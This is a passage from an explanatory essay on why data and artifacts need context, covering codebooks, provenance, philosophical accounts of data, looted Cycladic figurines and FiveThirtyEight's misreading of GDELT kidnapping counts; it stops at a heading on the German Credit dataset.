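# Why data and artifacts need context, and whether documentation supplies it

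## What must a stranger be told to read a dataset?

Data are recorded values, texts, images or measurements that someone uses as evidence. A dataset is a collection of data assembled to be used together, such as a spreadsheet of hospital readings or a folder of ten thousand photographs. Koesten, Gregory and colleagues note in *Talking datasets* (2019) that an increasingly common account, by the information scientist Christine Borgman, defines data as whatever researchers use as evidence, so the same file may be data to one person and not to another.

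A file rarely holds everything a reader needs to interpret it. The unit of measurement may be in a manual, and a nurse may remember why some values are missing. Such outside facts are the data's context. They cover what the values stand for, how and why people produced them, and what their limits are. Documentation is any written account that accompanies data to supply this context. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether data without context have no meaning or only less meaning, but either way someone has to supply the missing facts.

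Anyone who uses data without having helped make them is an outsider and needs those facts. There are many outsiders, because sharing data is now standard practice in most academic disciplines, often because a funder or journal requires it, according to *From Data Creator to Data Reuser* (Borgman and Groth, 2024). Archaeologists face a similar problem with an excavated pot, as do software developers with a computer model that another company built. Pots, models and datasets are all artifacts, meaning made things that outsiders must interpret.

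### Four numbers in a column

In an invented example, a hospital's spreadsheet reaches someone who has never been there. One column has no heading and contains the values 38.2, 37.9, 99 and 38.5.

A stranger must be told what the values in a dataset measure. Without that, they can correctly calculate a mean of 53.4 but can't tell whether it is a mean of weights in kilograms, percentages, prices or something else.

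Now suppose the stranger is also told that the column is body temperature in degrees Celsius. Three of the values look like mild fevers, but no patient has a temperature of 99 °C. The stranger still has to decide what to do with the 99, and two reasonable guesses give different means. Perhaps someone meant 39 and hit the wrong key, in which case the mean is 38.4. Or perhaps one nurse had a Fahrenheit thermometer. The reading would then be about 37.2 °C, which is normal, and the mean would be about 38.0.

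Staff on this ward type 99 when they have no reading for a patient. Once told this, the stranger can drop the 99, average the other three values, and get 38.2.

That number is correct but easy to misuse. The stranger might report 38.2 °C as the average patient temperature on the ward, when the staff had measured only patients they suspected of having a fever. If another sixteen patients on the ward had temperatures around 36.8 °C, the mean for everyone except the patient with the missing reading would be about 37.0 °C. The stranger couldn't calculate that from the column, because it doesn't include those sixteen patients.

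The 38.2 describes three patients whom staff had picked out as probably feverish. A reader can use it to learn how hot such patients ran that day, but not to compare this ward with another, at least until they find out whether the other ward's staff suspect fever on the same grounds.

### Three kinds of context

In the example, "Celsius" and "99 means no reading" explain what a value stands for, and "only suspected fevers" describes how people produced and selected the values. Whether the data are fit for comparing wards is a separate question, and the answer depends on the comparison as much as on the column.

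A stranger must be told what each value stands for, because datasets are full of codes that follow no common rule. *What is a codebook?*, a guide from SAMHSA, the US agency for mental health and substance abuse services, gives the example "9 = Missing Data". The Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *What are Codebooks?* uses −77 for "not applicable". Some codes are easier to misread. The CDC's *Calculated Variables in the 2023 BRFSS Data File* (2024) describes a column in a large US health survey that records the number of days on which a respondent's mental health was not good. The values 1 to 30 are days, but 88 means zero days. An analyst who removed 88 as an impossible value would exclude every respondent who had no bad days, and then report the mental health of the rest as that of the whole sample.

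A stranger needs to know how people produced and selected the values, because two columns can have the same name, codes and units and still record different things. In a hypothetical case from the blog API Evangelist, 70% of one group and 50% of another are recorded as able to read English. The first group answered an online questionnaire about themselves, while an interviewer visited the second group and asked them to read aloud from a piece of paper. The second group seems to need help more urgently, but the gap may come entirely from the difference in testing.

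How completely hospital staff measure a patient can depend on the illness. *Measuring vital signs in children with fever at the emergency department* covers European hospitals, some of which follow the British NICE recommendations on which signs to measure. In those hospitals, staff took the complete set for 1,450 of 3,014 children under five, or 48%. The odds of getting the full set were 3.75 times as high for a child with a lower-airway infection as for a child whose fever had no evident source. Keeping only the complete rows, a common first step in cleaning a table, would therefore over-represent children with lower-airway infections.

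The gaps can also be much larger than an outsider would assume. *An observational study of monitoring of vital signs in children* examined admissions to Kenyan hospitals and found temperature, pulse and breathing rate all on record for 57% of the children, and none of the three for 8.4%. Clinicians had recorded blood pressure for fewer than 2%, so the researchers gave up collecting it.

A stranger must also be told which instrument took the measurements, because a column of temperatures with one decimal place can look much more exact than the thermometer was. *The diagnostic accuracy of digital, infrared and mercury-in-glass thermometers* warns health professionals to expect large errors in temperature readings.

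What a stranger must be told about a dataset depends partly on what they want to use it for. Borgman and Groth illustrate this with an imagined dataset on energy use in one region. Climate modellers would need detailed descriptions of when the measurements were taken, while teachers would benefit more from explanatory material for a class, and policy makers from file formats that their own tools can open. *Lost or found?* (2019), a survey of researchers, provides some evidence for this pattern. The information that respondents thought important when judging data varied with their intended use. File format, for instance, was associated with teaching. Information on how others had processed and handled the data mattered for uses in every phase of research, which suggests that facts about production are hard to do without, whatever the purpose.

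### What a codebook can list

A codebook, or data dictionary, lists what each variable (what a column records) and each code in a dataset means. For the hospital column, it would need an entry for the unit and another for the 99.

Codebooks handle the first kind of context well because the list of codes is finite, so someone can check that each one has an entry. An account of events can't be checked for completeness this way. If the night shift left sleeping patients alone, for example, the codebook could omit that fact without having an empty cell.

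Guides to writing codebooks show roughly the same split. SAMHSA says a typical codebook includes a survey's exact questions, its response codes and its codes for missing data. SAMHSA lists the survey's objectives, design and data collection methods separately, among the things a codebook "may also contain".

A codebook entry can hold some of this context. *Creating a Codebook*, from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, recommends that each entry state the population the variable refers to, where that applies. The hospital could write "patients with suspected fever" next to "degrees Celsius", which would prevent the worst misreading. But anyone comparing two wards would also need to know who suspected the fever and why, and explaining that takes a written account of what happened.

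Fitness for use is even harder to capture in a list. The makers can state why they collected the data and which uses they advise against, but they cannot list every use that strangers will think of later. Users therefore have to judge fitness partly for themselves, which they can only do with a decent account of how the data were produced.

### Metadata, provenance, labels and annotation

Several other terms overlap with "codebook" and "documentation", and people use some of them loosely.

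Metadata are structured data about data, such as column names, units, dates and the licence. *Understanding Metadata* (Riley, 2017) defines them more broadly as "the information we create, store, and share to describe things". Metadata can themselves need context. Borgman and Groth describe astronomers in California who use telescopes in Hawaii. The telescopes' software stamps each observation in Coordinated Universal Time, but the astronomers plan by local clocks, and their schedule spans three time zones and usually two calendar dates. An observation from "tonight" can therefore carry tomorrow's date. The time stamp is accurate, but a reader who takes it for local time will put the observation on the wrong day.

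Provenance is the record of where data or an object came from and what people have done to it since. *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C, divides this record into entities (things), activities (what happened to them) and agents (who or what was responsible). In the invented hospital, the spreadsheet is an entity, the measuring round and the later export from the hospital's system are activities, and the nurse and the export software are agents. The standard itself gives the example of a car that was designed in Japan, manufactured in Korea, shipped to Boston, sold, driven to Cambridge and serviced there.

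A label is a category that a person or a program assigns to an item in a dataset. Suppose the hospital adds a column headed "fever", with yes or no for each patient. A child with a temperature of 38.2 °C could get either label, depending on how the hospital defines fever. *Management of children with fever and neutropenia* surveyed 51 children's cancer centres in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Three centres count a single reading above 38 °C as fever, so they would label this child yes. One centre requires a reading above 39 °C and would label the child no. Forty centres accept either one reading above 38.5 °C or a reading above 38 °C that is repeated an hour later, so they would need a second measurement to decide.

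To train a machine-learning model, developers typically give it many labeled examples, such as photographs with the name of the animal in each, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come closer to the labels. The developers then test the model on examples outside the training set and count how often its outputs match the labels. A model trained on the "fever" column would learn one hospital's definition of fever, and would score well on a test that used the same definition. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that every machine-learning model depends on datasets, and proposes that each dataset come with a datasheet in which its makers answer a set of questions about why and how they made it.

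"Annotation" has two easily confused senses. It can mean an explanatory note attached to data, like a comment in the margin of a spreadsheet. Koesten and colleagues list such notes among the things that help people understand a dataset. In machine learning and linguistics, it usually means assigning labels, as it does in *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues, 2026). The paper's example is a news article on African swine fever, in which the whole text gets the label "relevant", one sentence gets "assessment/consequence", and the words "pigs" and "wild boar" get "affected host". "Labelling" is a plainer word for this second sense, and using it leaves "annotation" free to mean an explanatory note.

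Boudoua and colleagues advise having at least two experts independently label a sample, compare their results, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the instructions before anyone labels the rest. Those instructions are documentation, and without them an outsider who sees an item labeled "relevant" can't know what it was relevant to.

### Why makers and users part ways

Staff on the invented ward don't need a note on what 99 means, because they typed it. Problems start when outsiders receive the file, because the people who made it had no reason to write down what all their colleagues knew. In a passage quoted on the site FlowingData, Catherine D'Ignazio observes that institutions typically collect data for their own internal purposes and name the columns accordingly. D'Ignazio's students once spent several weeks on a dataset of toxic chemical releases, trying to work out the difference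 between two columns called "PROD.WASTE(8.1_THRU_8.7)" and "8.8_ONE-TIME_RELEASE".

Koesten and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers from many disciplines and showed each of them an unfamiliar spreadsheet of swine flu data by country. One participant wondered whether the heading "long" had to do with longevity, then noticed the negative numbers and gave up. The heading meant longitude, but knowing that would not have been quite enough, because the row for Australia has its longitude and latitude swapped. Another participant noticed that Armenia had three deaths in one column and a blank in the column for whether there were any. Others got past the codes but asked how the figures were produced, for instance whether the deaths were a full count from hospitals or an estimate from a sample. Many could not put the data in context at all, in part because they did not know what the spreadsheet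 was for.

The same researchers had also brought their own data. They complained about unexplained abbreviations in the swine flu sheet, but then used unexplained ones from their own fields. One, a liver specialist, said "AFP" was very well known by everybody. It is hard to notice when understanding your own data depends on knowledge that a stranger may lack.

Borgman and Groth describe six dimensions of distance between a dataset's maker and its user. The distance depends on their fields, their methods, whether they have ever worked together, how much care an archive has put into the data, their purposes, and how much time has passed. Time can also distance makers from their own data. A participant in the swine flu study had once known a codebook by heart but, ten years later, would have to look things up in it.

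Strangers also differ in what they need to be told. *Searching Data* (2017), a review of how researchers look for data, reports that novices especially want supporting details, such as coding procedures and how the makers merged datasets. Yet many researchers in *Talking datasets* thought that close colleagues would need finer detail than outsiders on how the data came about. One of them, who works with Danish health records, would not tell colleagues that birth weight is in grams, because everyone in the field expects grams. Those colleagues would still need to know where the 2,000 women in the dataset came from, and whether the records were from last year or from thirty years ago.

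## Are data meaningless without context?

People who call data meaningless without context may be making any of three claims. The column with no heading from the invented hospital ward (38.2, 37.9, 99, 38.5) shows how the claims differ.

The strongest claim is that a column of numbers means nothing until someone supplies the context. A weaker claim is that the column could mean several things and its contents don't determine which. Philosophers call this underdetermination of interpretation by data. The weakest claim is only that people easily misread data without context, for instance by including a 99 in an average when it marks a missing value.

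Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. A nurse from a different hospital might correctly guess that the column holds temperatures in Celsius and that 99 is a code. The numbers would still underdetermine their interpretation, because they could have come from somewhere else, but the nurse would have read them correctly.

How much documentation to demand depends partly on whether data without context are meaningless or merely easy to misread. An undocumented dataset is worthless if it is meaningless, but one that is only easy to misread may be well worth having, and a few lines of warning could prevent most of the harm.

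### Why critics say that no data are raw

"Raw data" usually means values as they came from the instrument or the respondent, before anyone has processed or interpreted them. Geoffrey Bowker wrote in *Memory Practices in the Sciences* (2005) that the phrase is "both an oxymoron and a bad idea". The essay collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013) takes its title from that remark, and Gitelman and Jackson argue for Bowker's claim in their introduction.

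Gitelman and Jackson think that interpretation begins when people generate data, though people tend to talk as if scientists interpret data only after collecting, storing and processing them. The world does not come divided into entries, so whoever generates data must decide what counts as a separate item and which items belong together. These decisions are interpretations, and each discipline has its own norms for making them.

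On the ward, somebody decided to record temperature, to keep one number per patient, and to have staff type a number even when they had no reading. Gitelman and Jackson's own examples include astronomers who wanted to know how the moon's motion has changed over the centuries. The astronomers relied partly on classical authors' descriptions of eclipses, so they had to judge how far to trust each author before they had data to calculate with.

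These premises are hard to dispute. Gitelman and Jackson themselves doubt that anyone could disagree, and they compare "raw data" to "jumbo shrimp", another self-contradictory phrase that people keep using. They offer the title more as a reminder than as a thesis, and they don't conclude that objectivity is a myth.

Gitelman and Jackson's argument does not support the claim that data mean nothing on their own. If makers build interpretation into data, then the data reach the reader with plenty of meaning. The reader may not notice some of it, which is a reason to expect misreading. Gitelman and Jackson quote Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's explanation that the easier a classification system is to use, the harder it is to see.

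An essay in the same collection, by Ellen Gruber Garvey, describes how the Grimké sisters gathered clippings from Southern newspapers to document the horrors of slavery. Advertisements for runaway slaves became evidence against the people who had placed them. A slaveholder and an abolitionist could have agreed on what such an advertisement said while disagreeing completely about what it was evidence for. The example therefore shows underdetermination only in what the advertisement could help to prove.

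Daniel Rosenberg's essay on the history of the word "data" explains why people easily forget all this. The word is Latin for "things given", and Rosenberg argues that its function is rhetorical. Data are whatever the parties to an argument take as given before it begins. Data can be bad or incomplete and still be data, whereas a fact must be true. Calling something data therefore makes it sound settled without showing that it is. But bad data still have a meaning, as a false sentence does, so this history too explains misreading and doesn't show that data are meaningless.

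Later books make the same point with different emphases. In *All Data Are Local* (2019), Yanni Loukissas argues that people make data in particular places, with local tools and habits, and that an outsider should study the setting as well as the dataset. In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein argue that data are products of unequal power relations, and that an analyst who ignores this will get things wrong. Both books are mainly about how outsiders misread data, and both assume that an outsider who learned enough about the setting could read the data well.

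### Leonelli's relational account

The philosopher Sabina Leonelli goes further and builds context into the definition of data. *What Counts as Scientific Data* (Leonelli, 2015) defines a datum as any object that people treat as potential evidence for one or more claims about phenomena and can circulate among themselves. The object must be able to circulate because science is a social activity, in which other people need to be able to inspect the evidence for a claim. On this account, nothing is data in itself, but a photograph, a blood sample or a colony of genetically engineered mice can be data if it meets both conditions.

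Leonelli argues against the representational view, which holds that data depict some part of reality regardless of who looks at them or why. The view has an obvious appeal. In an example from Leonelli's 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Scientific Research and Big Data*, a teacher counts the students in a class and writes the number in the register. If the teacher correctly counted 27, there were 27 students, even if nobody ever uses the register as evidence.

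Leonelli makes two objections to the representational view. One is that researchers often produce data without knowing what phenomenon the data document. They may have access to an instrument and hope its output will suggest new questions. This objection seems weak, because data can represent something even if no one knows what it is. A security camera left running overnight will record a burglar whether or not anyone expected one.

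Leonelli also objects that defining data by one attribute would hide the fact that the same data can serve as evidence about many different phenomena. This is a good argument for underdetermination. Like the runaway advertisements, though, it concerns what data are evidence for and doesn't settle whether the values themselves stand for something definite.

Leonelli also writes that "there is no such thing as data in and of themselves", which follows from Leonelli's definition of data. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a tourist's photograph of a plant in a remote region. The photograph becomes a datum when a botanist uses it to study the region's plants, and stops being one if the botanist loses interest, even though the picture hasn't changed. Because this definition rules out data without context, it can't show that a stranger would learn nothing from a photograph found in a drawer.

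In a statement on the site of Falling Walls, a science organisation, Leonelli puts the point more strongly and says that the meaning of data "can only be discerned in relation to a specific context". Whether that is right depends on which context one means. Staff on the ward typed 99 to mean "no reading", so a stranger who reads it as a temperature is mistaken, whatever they want the data for. The circumstances in which people made the data determine what a value stands for, but what it is evidence for depends on the circumstances of its use, which can change with every new user.

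The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a principle from the philosophers Deborah Mayo and Aris Spanos that data are poor evidence for a hypothesis if the method that produced them had little or no ability to find flaws in that hypothesis even if it were false. For example, the hypothesis might be that the average patient on the ward has a fever. Staff took the temperature only of patients they suspected of having one, so the column would have looked much the same whether the hypothesis was true or false. If staff had picked patients at random, the same four entries would have been better evidence. A reader who has only the entries cannot tell how staff chose the patients, so the entries alone don't determine how well they support the hypothesis. This conclusion doesn't depend on Leonelli's definition.

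Leonelli concludes that the information in data cannot be separated from their form. One objection is that a dataset's content stays the same in every copy, as a novel's does in every edition. Leonelli replies that people reformat data as they pass them on, and that these changes can matter as much to the data's value as the original measurement did. But Leonelli also grants that copying or reformatting a dataset need not alter its scientific significance. Biologists, for instance, store DNA sequences in several file formats. If converting a file preserves the order of the letters, it preserves the part of the data that most geneticists want.

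### What happens when data scientists lack context

These philosophical arguments don't show how often missing context causes problems in practice. In *Critique and Contribute* (2017), Neff, Tanweer and colleagues sorted the academic criticism of data science into four claims and compared each with their observations of data scientists and engineers at work. The claims are that data involve interpretation, that their meaning depends on context, that they are products of the people and tools behind them, and that people use them to negotiate and communicate values.

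To illustrate interpretation, they describe a team that studied whether public transport served different communities equally. The team's data came from prepaid cards that passengers tapped when they boarded, so "ridership" left out everyone who paid in cash. The team realised that poorer passengers might be more likely to do so. One researcher complained that the agency had designed "a payment system, not a data system". The data accurately recorded card payments, but an analyst who took them as a record of all passengers would misread them.

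In one case, an oceanographer referred to as Rachel was working with measurements from dozens of expeditions. Rachel noticed an abrupt jump in the results and traced it to a single cruise, but nothing in the dataset explained it. A researcher who had been on board explained that somebody had adjusted the instrument's sensitivity, so Rachel could correct for the difference and keep the measurements. The data alone were not enough to determine whether the jump came from the instrument or the sea, and the difference mattered to the result.

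The instrument's setting was context for Rachel, but it would be data for an engineer who wanted to know how often crews adjust their equipment. Neff and colleagues quote Christine Borgman's remark that "what are data to one researcher are context to another". Her point implies that no fixed line separates a dataset from its documentation, but it doesn't favour any of the three claims about meaning.

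Some data are products of negotiation as well as measurement. Neff and colleagues observed engineers who were predicting the energy use of a planned hospital. The engineers used industry-standard software, but they had to choose assumptions based partly on guesses about what the hospital's owners wanted. The owners had set an ambitious target for energy use but gave signs that they cared more about keeping construction costs low. A reader who saw only the predicted figure could easily think it described just the building, when it also reflected the engineers' guesses about the owners.

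In the example on values, by contrast, more context would not have solved the problem. A team building a navigation app for wheelchair users wanted to use OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. The map recorded pavements and dropped kerbs only as attributes of streets, so the app could not plot a route along a pavement. Everyone involved understood what the entries meant, but the map's makers had organised it around other people's needs, and the team had to campaign for a new standard.

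The data still had some meaning in all of these cases. Neff and colleagues report critics' warning that data "lose meaning and value" when people neglect context, and data can lose some meaning without losing all of it. The people they observed mostly knew about these problems and talked about them daily. They caution that their settings were unusually free from commercial pressure, so data scientists elsewhere may have less time for such conversations.

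### Do the numbers speak for themselves?

The critics are often responding to a certain kind of rhetoric more than to the daily work of data scientists. The best-known example is a 2008 article in which Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, announced the end of theory. With enough data, Anderson wrote, "the numbers speak for themselves". He argued that scientists could stop building models of how things work and let algorithms look for correlations in enormous datasets.

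Anderson pointed to Google, which ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links without knowing why one page was better than another. Google also translated between languages without a theory of either language. He also cited the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from the ocean and discovered thousands of species. Venter often knew nothing about a species except that its sequence was unlike any other in the database.

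Anderson was right that programs can do a lot with patterns alone. Translation programs that learned from large collections of text, without hand-written grammar rules, now work very well. But the examples don't show that numbers need no context. Google's engineers had to assume that a link to a page counts in its favour. Venter knew that the letters stood for the chemical units of DNA and that the samples came from seawater, and could call a sequence new only because other people had already matched the sequences in the database to species. Anderson conceded that Venter could say almost nothing about how the new organisms looked or lived. The article advised analysing data mathematically first and establishing the context later, so context is still needed.

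Having more data does not help if the same process selected all of them. The physicist Sean Carroll answered Anderson within days in *What Good is a Theory* (Carroll, 2008). He wrote that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would store about 15 petabytes of data a year but create 10 petabytes every second. At those rates, a year's archive would equal a second and a half of output. Physicists therefore rely on a "trigger", a system that decides almost instantly which events to keep. Someone who studied the archive without knowing the trigger's rules might mistake the events physicists chose to keep for a fair sample of what the machine produces, and ten more years of data would only make them more confident of this.

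### Structure and reference

A stronger objection to the claim that data are meaningless without context is that patterns in data exist regardless of who reads them. Suppose a stranger finds a file of 8,760 numbers that rise and fall once every 24 rows. Since 8,760 is 24 times 365, the file probably holds hourly readings for a year. If the daily peaks are highest in the middle of the file, the numbers may be air temperatures from somewhere in the northern hemisphere. They may equally be the electricity use of a city where people run air conditioning in summer. The stranger has learned a lot without any documentation but still doesn't know what the numbers measure.

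The structure of a dataset is the relations among its values, such as their order, their spacing, and which of them repeat or vary together. Its reference is what the values stand for in the world. A reader can work out the structure from the file, but the structure alone never determines the reference.

Converting the ward's three real readings from Celsius to Fahrenheit shows why. Multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32 turns 37.9, 38.2 and 38.5 into 100.22, 100.76 and 101.3. Every number changes, but the order stays the same, and the middle reading is still exactly halfway between the other two. Someone who knew only these relations couldn't tell which scale the staff had used, or even whether the numbers were temperatures, since readings of another quantity could be spaced the same way.

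The boldest claim is false if context means facts about the particular dataset, which is what people who call for documentation want makers to write down. The stranger with the 8,760 numbers learned something without any such facts. A defender of the claim can reply that the stranger did use context, because he or she knew that a day has 24 hours and a year 365 days. But if context includes everything a reader knows, down to how to read decimal digits, then every text is meaningless without it, and no documentation could make up for the lack.

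How well people and programs can infer what data refer to from the data's structure is an empirical question. In general, the richer the structure, the fewer interpretations fit it. A year of hourly readings fits far fewer interpretations than four numbers in a column, which could mean almost anything. Rachel knew to ask about one cruise because the measurements had enough structure to show that it was odd.

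Structure in data can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses overfitting, in which a machine-learning algorithm finds a pattern that holds in its training data but fails elsewhere. Testing on examples outside the training set can catch patterns that arose by chance, but not patterns that the collection method created. If someone split a thousand temperature readings from patients with suspected fever into a training set and a test set, both sets would suggest that patients have high temperatures.

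### Marble figures without findspots

Archaeologists face the same problem with objects. In the third millennium BC, people on the Cyclades, Greek islands in the Aegean, carved small marble human figures. The most important context for such a figure is its findspot, meaning where it lay in the ground and what lay near it. In the 1950s and 1960s the figures became fashionable with collectors, and looters dug up hundreds of them without recording anything. *Material and intellectual consequences of esteem for Cycladic figures* (Gill and Chippindale 1993) examines how collectors' admiration for the figures affected the evidence.

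Estimates of how many Cycladic figurines have a reliable origin vary. The Yale Review's *Cycladic Figurines and Their Mysteries* puts the number of known figurines at about 1,600, up to 90% of them from doubtful sources. The Museum of Cycladic Art's *The function and meaning of the cycladic figurines* gives about 1,400, 40% of them from systematic excavations. Smarthistory's *Consequences of collecting* gives well over a thousand, only about 200 of them from excavations by trained archaeologists.

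Much of the disagreement probably comes from one site, Kavos on the island of Keros. A single deposit there yielded 549 finds, about a third of all known figures. Gill later estimated that perhaps 45% of the figures have a reliable findspot if one counts the Kavos deposits, but only about 9% of the rest do.

Keros also shows what archaeologists can learn from a findspot. Looters had been there too, but enough remained for archaeologists to study the deposit as a whole. According to Current World Archaeology's *Keros island of broken figurines*, the archaeologist Colin Renfrew noticed that nearly all the breaks were ancient. The deposit held pieces of some 500 figurines and 2,500 marble vessels, but hardly any fitted together, and it lacked the chips that would have been left if the objects had been broken there. Renfrew concluded that islanders had deliberately broken the objects elsewhere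 and brought single pieces to Keros. Radiocarbon dating showed that they did this for about 500 years, from 2800 to 2300 BC. Someone who had only one fragment might see that the break was old, but could not discover that the matching piece was missing from the deposit.

The owner of a figure with no findspot can't date it from objects that lay beside it, or say whether it came from a grave or a house. Outside Keros, most excavated figurines come from graves, and the Museum of Cycladic Art reports that many scholars therefore connect them with funerary rituals, though their theories vary considerably. Scholars can't use the looted figures to decide between those theories. A review in The Art Newspaper (2017) of a book on the subject blames the destruction of context for the continuing uncertainty about the figures' chronology, function and meaning.

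People can still learn some things from a figure alone. Anyone can measure it and see how the carver shaped it, and a specialist can examine tool marks and traces of paint. Hendrix (2003), in *Painted Early Cycladic Figures*, found that certain painted motifs occur on a great many figures and others on only a few. Hendrix suggests that the common motifs expressed unity among scattered communities, and the rare ones the identity of a smaller group or an individual. A researcher can observe this pattern in a museum, but to explain what the motifs were for, Hendrix also drew on the contexts in which archaeologists had found some of the figures.

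All of this assumes that the figures are ancient. Classicizing Philadelphia's *Artwashing in Manhattan* reports Gill's criticism of an exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, where some of the figures may be modern fakes and there is no way to tell. The museum tells visitors that no scientific test can authenticate a stone artwork.

Style is not a safe guide either. The art historian Pat Getz-Preziosi grouped many of the figures by their features and attributed each group to an individual ancient carver. Some of these carvers have no work from a secure findspot, and Gill and Chippindale call them "inadequate sculptors". Several such groups, including the works of the "Stafford Master", turned out to be modern. The resemblance that Getz-Preziosi saw could have been real, but it pointed to a workshop some four thousand years younger than anyone had supposed.

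In *A Corrupt Cycladic Corpus of Marble Figures*, Tsirogiannis, Gill and Chippindale (2025) examine how two university museums, a public museum and a private collector acquired their figures. They conclude that these collections "can add nothing to our knowledge" of the Early Bronze Age in the Aegean. This is close to saying that the objects are meaningless without context.

The same three researchers published an interview with a forger that makes their pessimism easier to understand. The forger, who worked in Greece in the late 1980s, said he used sugar and acid to make the surface of fresh marble look ancient. He and a colleague carved details with obsidian, the volcanic glass that Bronze Age carvers used, because experts look for its traces under a microscope. They buried some pieces in buckets of island soil with a plant on top, and they based the proportions of their pieces on museum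 copies. The researchers could not confirm the whole story but think it is probably true.

If so, even a perfect match with the excavated figures is weak evidence that a figure is ancient, because a competent forger would have aimed for that match. The principle from Mayo and Spanos applies here as it did in the ward example. An unusual figure is also weak evidence, since it may be a rare ancient piece or a forger's invention.

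Still, "nothing" seems too strong. If a figure without a findspot is genuine, its paint and tool marks are traces of Bronze Age work, and a researcher who later found the same motif in an excavated grave would have some reason to look at it again. A fake would instead be evidence of what twentieth-century buyers wanted. A researcher can't tell from the figure alone which it is, and for someone studying the Bronze Age that is nearly as bad as the figure having no meaning.

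Tsirogiannis and colleagues propose dividing the known figures into four parts so that researchers can use the ones they trust. Gill calls one part "An Outcast Corpus" on the blog Looting Matters (2026). The division limits the damage but does not recover the lost context. Rachel could find someone from the cruise and ask about the instrument, but the looters who emptied the Cycladic graves left no notes, and nobody can put the figures back to see what lay beside them.

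## What errors follow when users do not know how the data were made?

A curator can see that a marble figure has no recorded findspot. Missing information about how a dataset was made is harder to notice, because the columns still have headings and the calculations run without error messages. Users then tend to guess what is missing, often without realising it.

### Counting kidnappings in Nigeria

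On 14 April 2014, the militant group Boko Haram kidnapped 276 girls from a school in Chibok, in north-eastern Nigeria. A few weeks later, the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight published an article by Mona Chalabi that presented the abduction as part of a worsening trend. Chalabi took the numbers from GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone. GDELT's software converts news from around the world into a table in which each row records who did what to whom, where and when.

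The Dish's *An Effort To Eradicate Education, Ctd* (2014) quotes the article at length. Chalabi extracted 25,247 Nigerian kidnappings from the database and reported that the yearly number rose from two in 1983 to 3,608 in 2013. According to Daniel Solomon's critique for OpenNews, *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data*, FiveThirtyEight also reported 2,285 kidnappings in the first four months of 2014, 151 of them on the day of the Chibok abduction.

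Those 151 rows were reports of one crime. Erin Simpson, a social scientist who had worked closely with GDELT's community, explained on Twitter that the database draws on news stories, whose number had grown exponentially, and isn't designed to track separate kidnappings.

Suppose a country has 100 kidnappings every year. In the 1980s, two of the newspapers GDELT reads report each one, and thirty years later twenty do. If every report makes a row, the count rises from 200 to 2,000 while the number of kidnappings stays the same. Chalabi had considered this problem, and wrote that the increase was so large that it was "probably not solely the result of better reporting". But however large an increase is, no one can tell from the kidnapping rows alone how much of it comes from the growth of news.

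Chalabi later tried to correct for this by comparing the number of kidnapping rows with the number of all rows GDELT recorded that day. This works in the invented country if news on every subject grew tenfold. It fails when one kidnapping gets far more attention than usual, as Chibok did, because kidnapping rows then make up a larger share of all rows even if kidnappings haven't increased. Solomon thought readers could learn a lot about biases in international reporting from the adjusted figures, but very little about kidnapping.

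Solomon also had evidence from outside GDELT that cast doubt on the trend. A rebel movement in the Niger Delta had kidnapped people much more often in the 2000s than Boko Haram did later. Yet Chalabi's chart showed far fewer kidnappings a day in that decade than in early 2014.

A second article, on 13 May, made matters worse by mapping the kidnappings. When a news report doesn't say where in Nigeria an event happened, GDELT assigns the event to the centre of the country. The map therefore showed a hotspot in the central state of Kaduna, and much of its prominence came from reports that gave no location within Nigeria.

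FiveThirtyEight then added a long correction, which Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) reproduces. The editors admitted that some of the errors were "fundamental to the analysis" and that the article should have referred only to media reports of kidnappings. They added that GDELT often fails to remove duplicate reports of an event because the reports conflict. In the first week after the Chibok abduction, for example, the reported number of girls abducted went from more than 100 to 200, down to 130 and up to 234.

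Chalabi could have avoided the error on the map by reading the manual. GDELT's *Data Format Codebook* (2013), which came out almost nine months earlier, explains that a report matched only to a country gets the coordinates of the country's centre. It also lists a code that marks these rows, so users can leave them out.

The codebook would probably not have prevented the error in the count. It calls each row an event record and lists a column for the number of articles that mention the event, so a careful reader would conclude that ten articles about one kidnapping make one row with a 10 in that column. It doesn't say that a single event can fill several rows. It advises users to adjust the number of articles for the changing volume of news, but gives no such advice about the number of rows.

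D'Ignazio and Klein blame GDELT more than the journalist. In their *Data Feminism* chapter on the case, which appears online as ROTEL's *Principle*, they point out that GDELT called its product the GDELT Event Database and promised in the documentation not to include an event twice. They ask how an outsider could have known to distrust both the name and the promise. They also complain that the documentation gave no guidance on which research questions suited the data.

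Their own account contains a small error of the same type. They write that FiveThirtyEight had reported more than 3,608 kidnappings "of young women", but the passage in The Dish doesn't mention the victims' sex. The GDELT category behind the number also covered hijackings and hostage-taking.

One sentence in the codebook would have prevented the original article: "One kidnapping can fill many rows, and the number of rows grows with the amount of news."

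GDELT still contains duplicates. *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* (2025) examined American events on 48 days in 2021 and found that as many as 20% of rows were duplicates. It counted rows as duplicates if they had the same participants, event type and location and were less than 24 hours apart. This method misses duplicates that list different participants, and it can wrongly merge two similar crimes in one city. The overall share is also a poor guide to how often famous events are duplicated. If all 151 rows for 14 April 2014 were about Chibok, more than 99% of them were redundant.

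Hoffmann's *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* discusses a 2020 story in *The Economist* which said that political protests had become more widespread and more frequent. The story relied on a think tank's analysis of GDELT data. As with kidnappings, a reader would want to know how the analysts had separated growth in protests from growth in news about them before accepting the trend.

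### The wrong code table for German Credit

GDELT's codebook was unclear about what a row meant. The German Credit dataset's code table was clear, but many of its entries were wrong.

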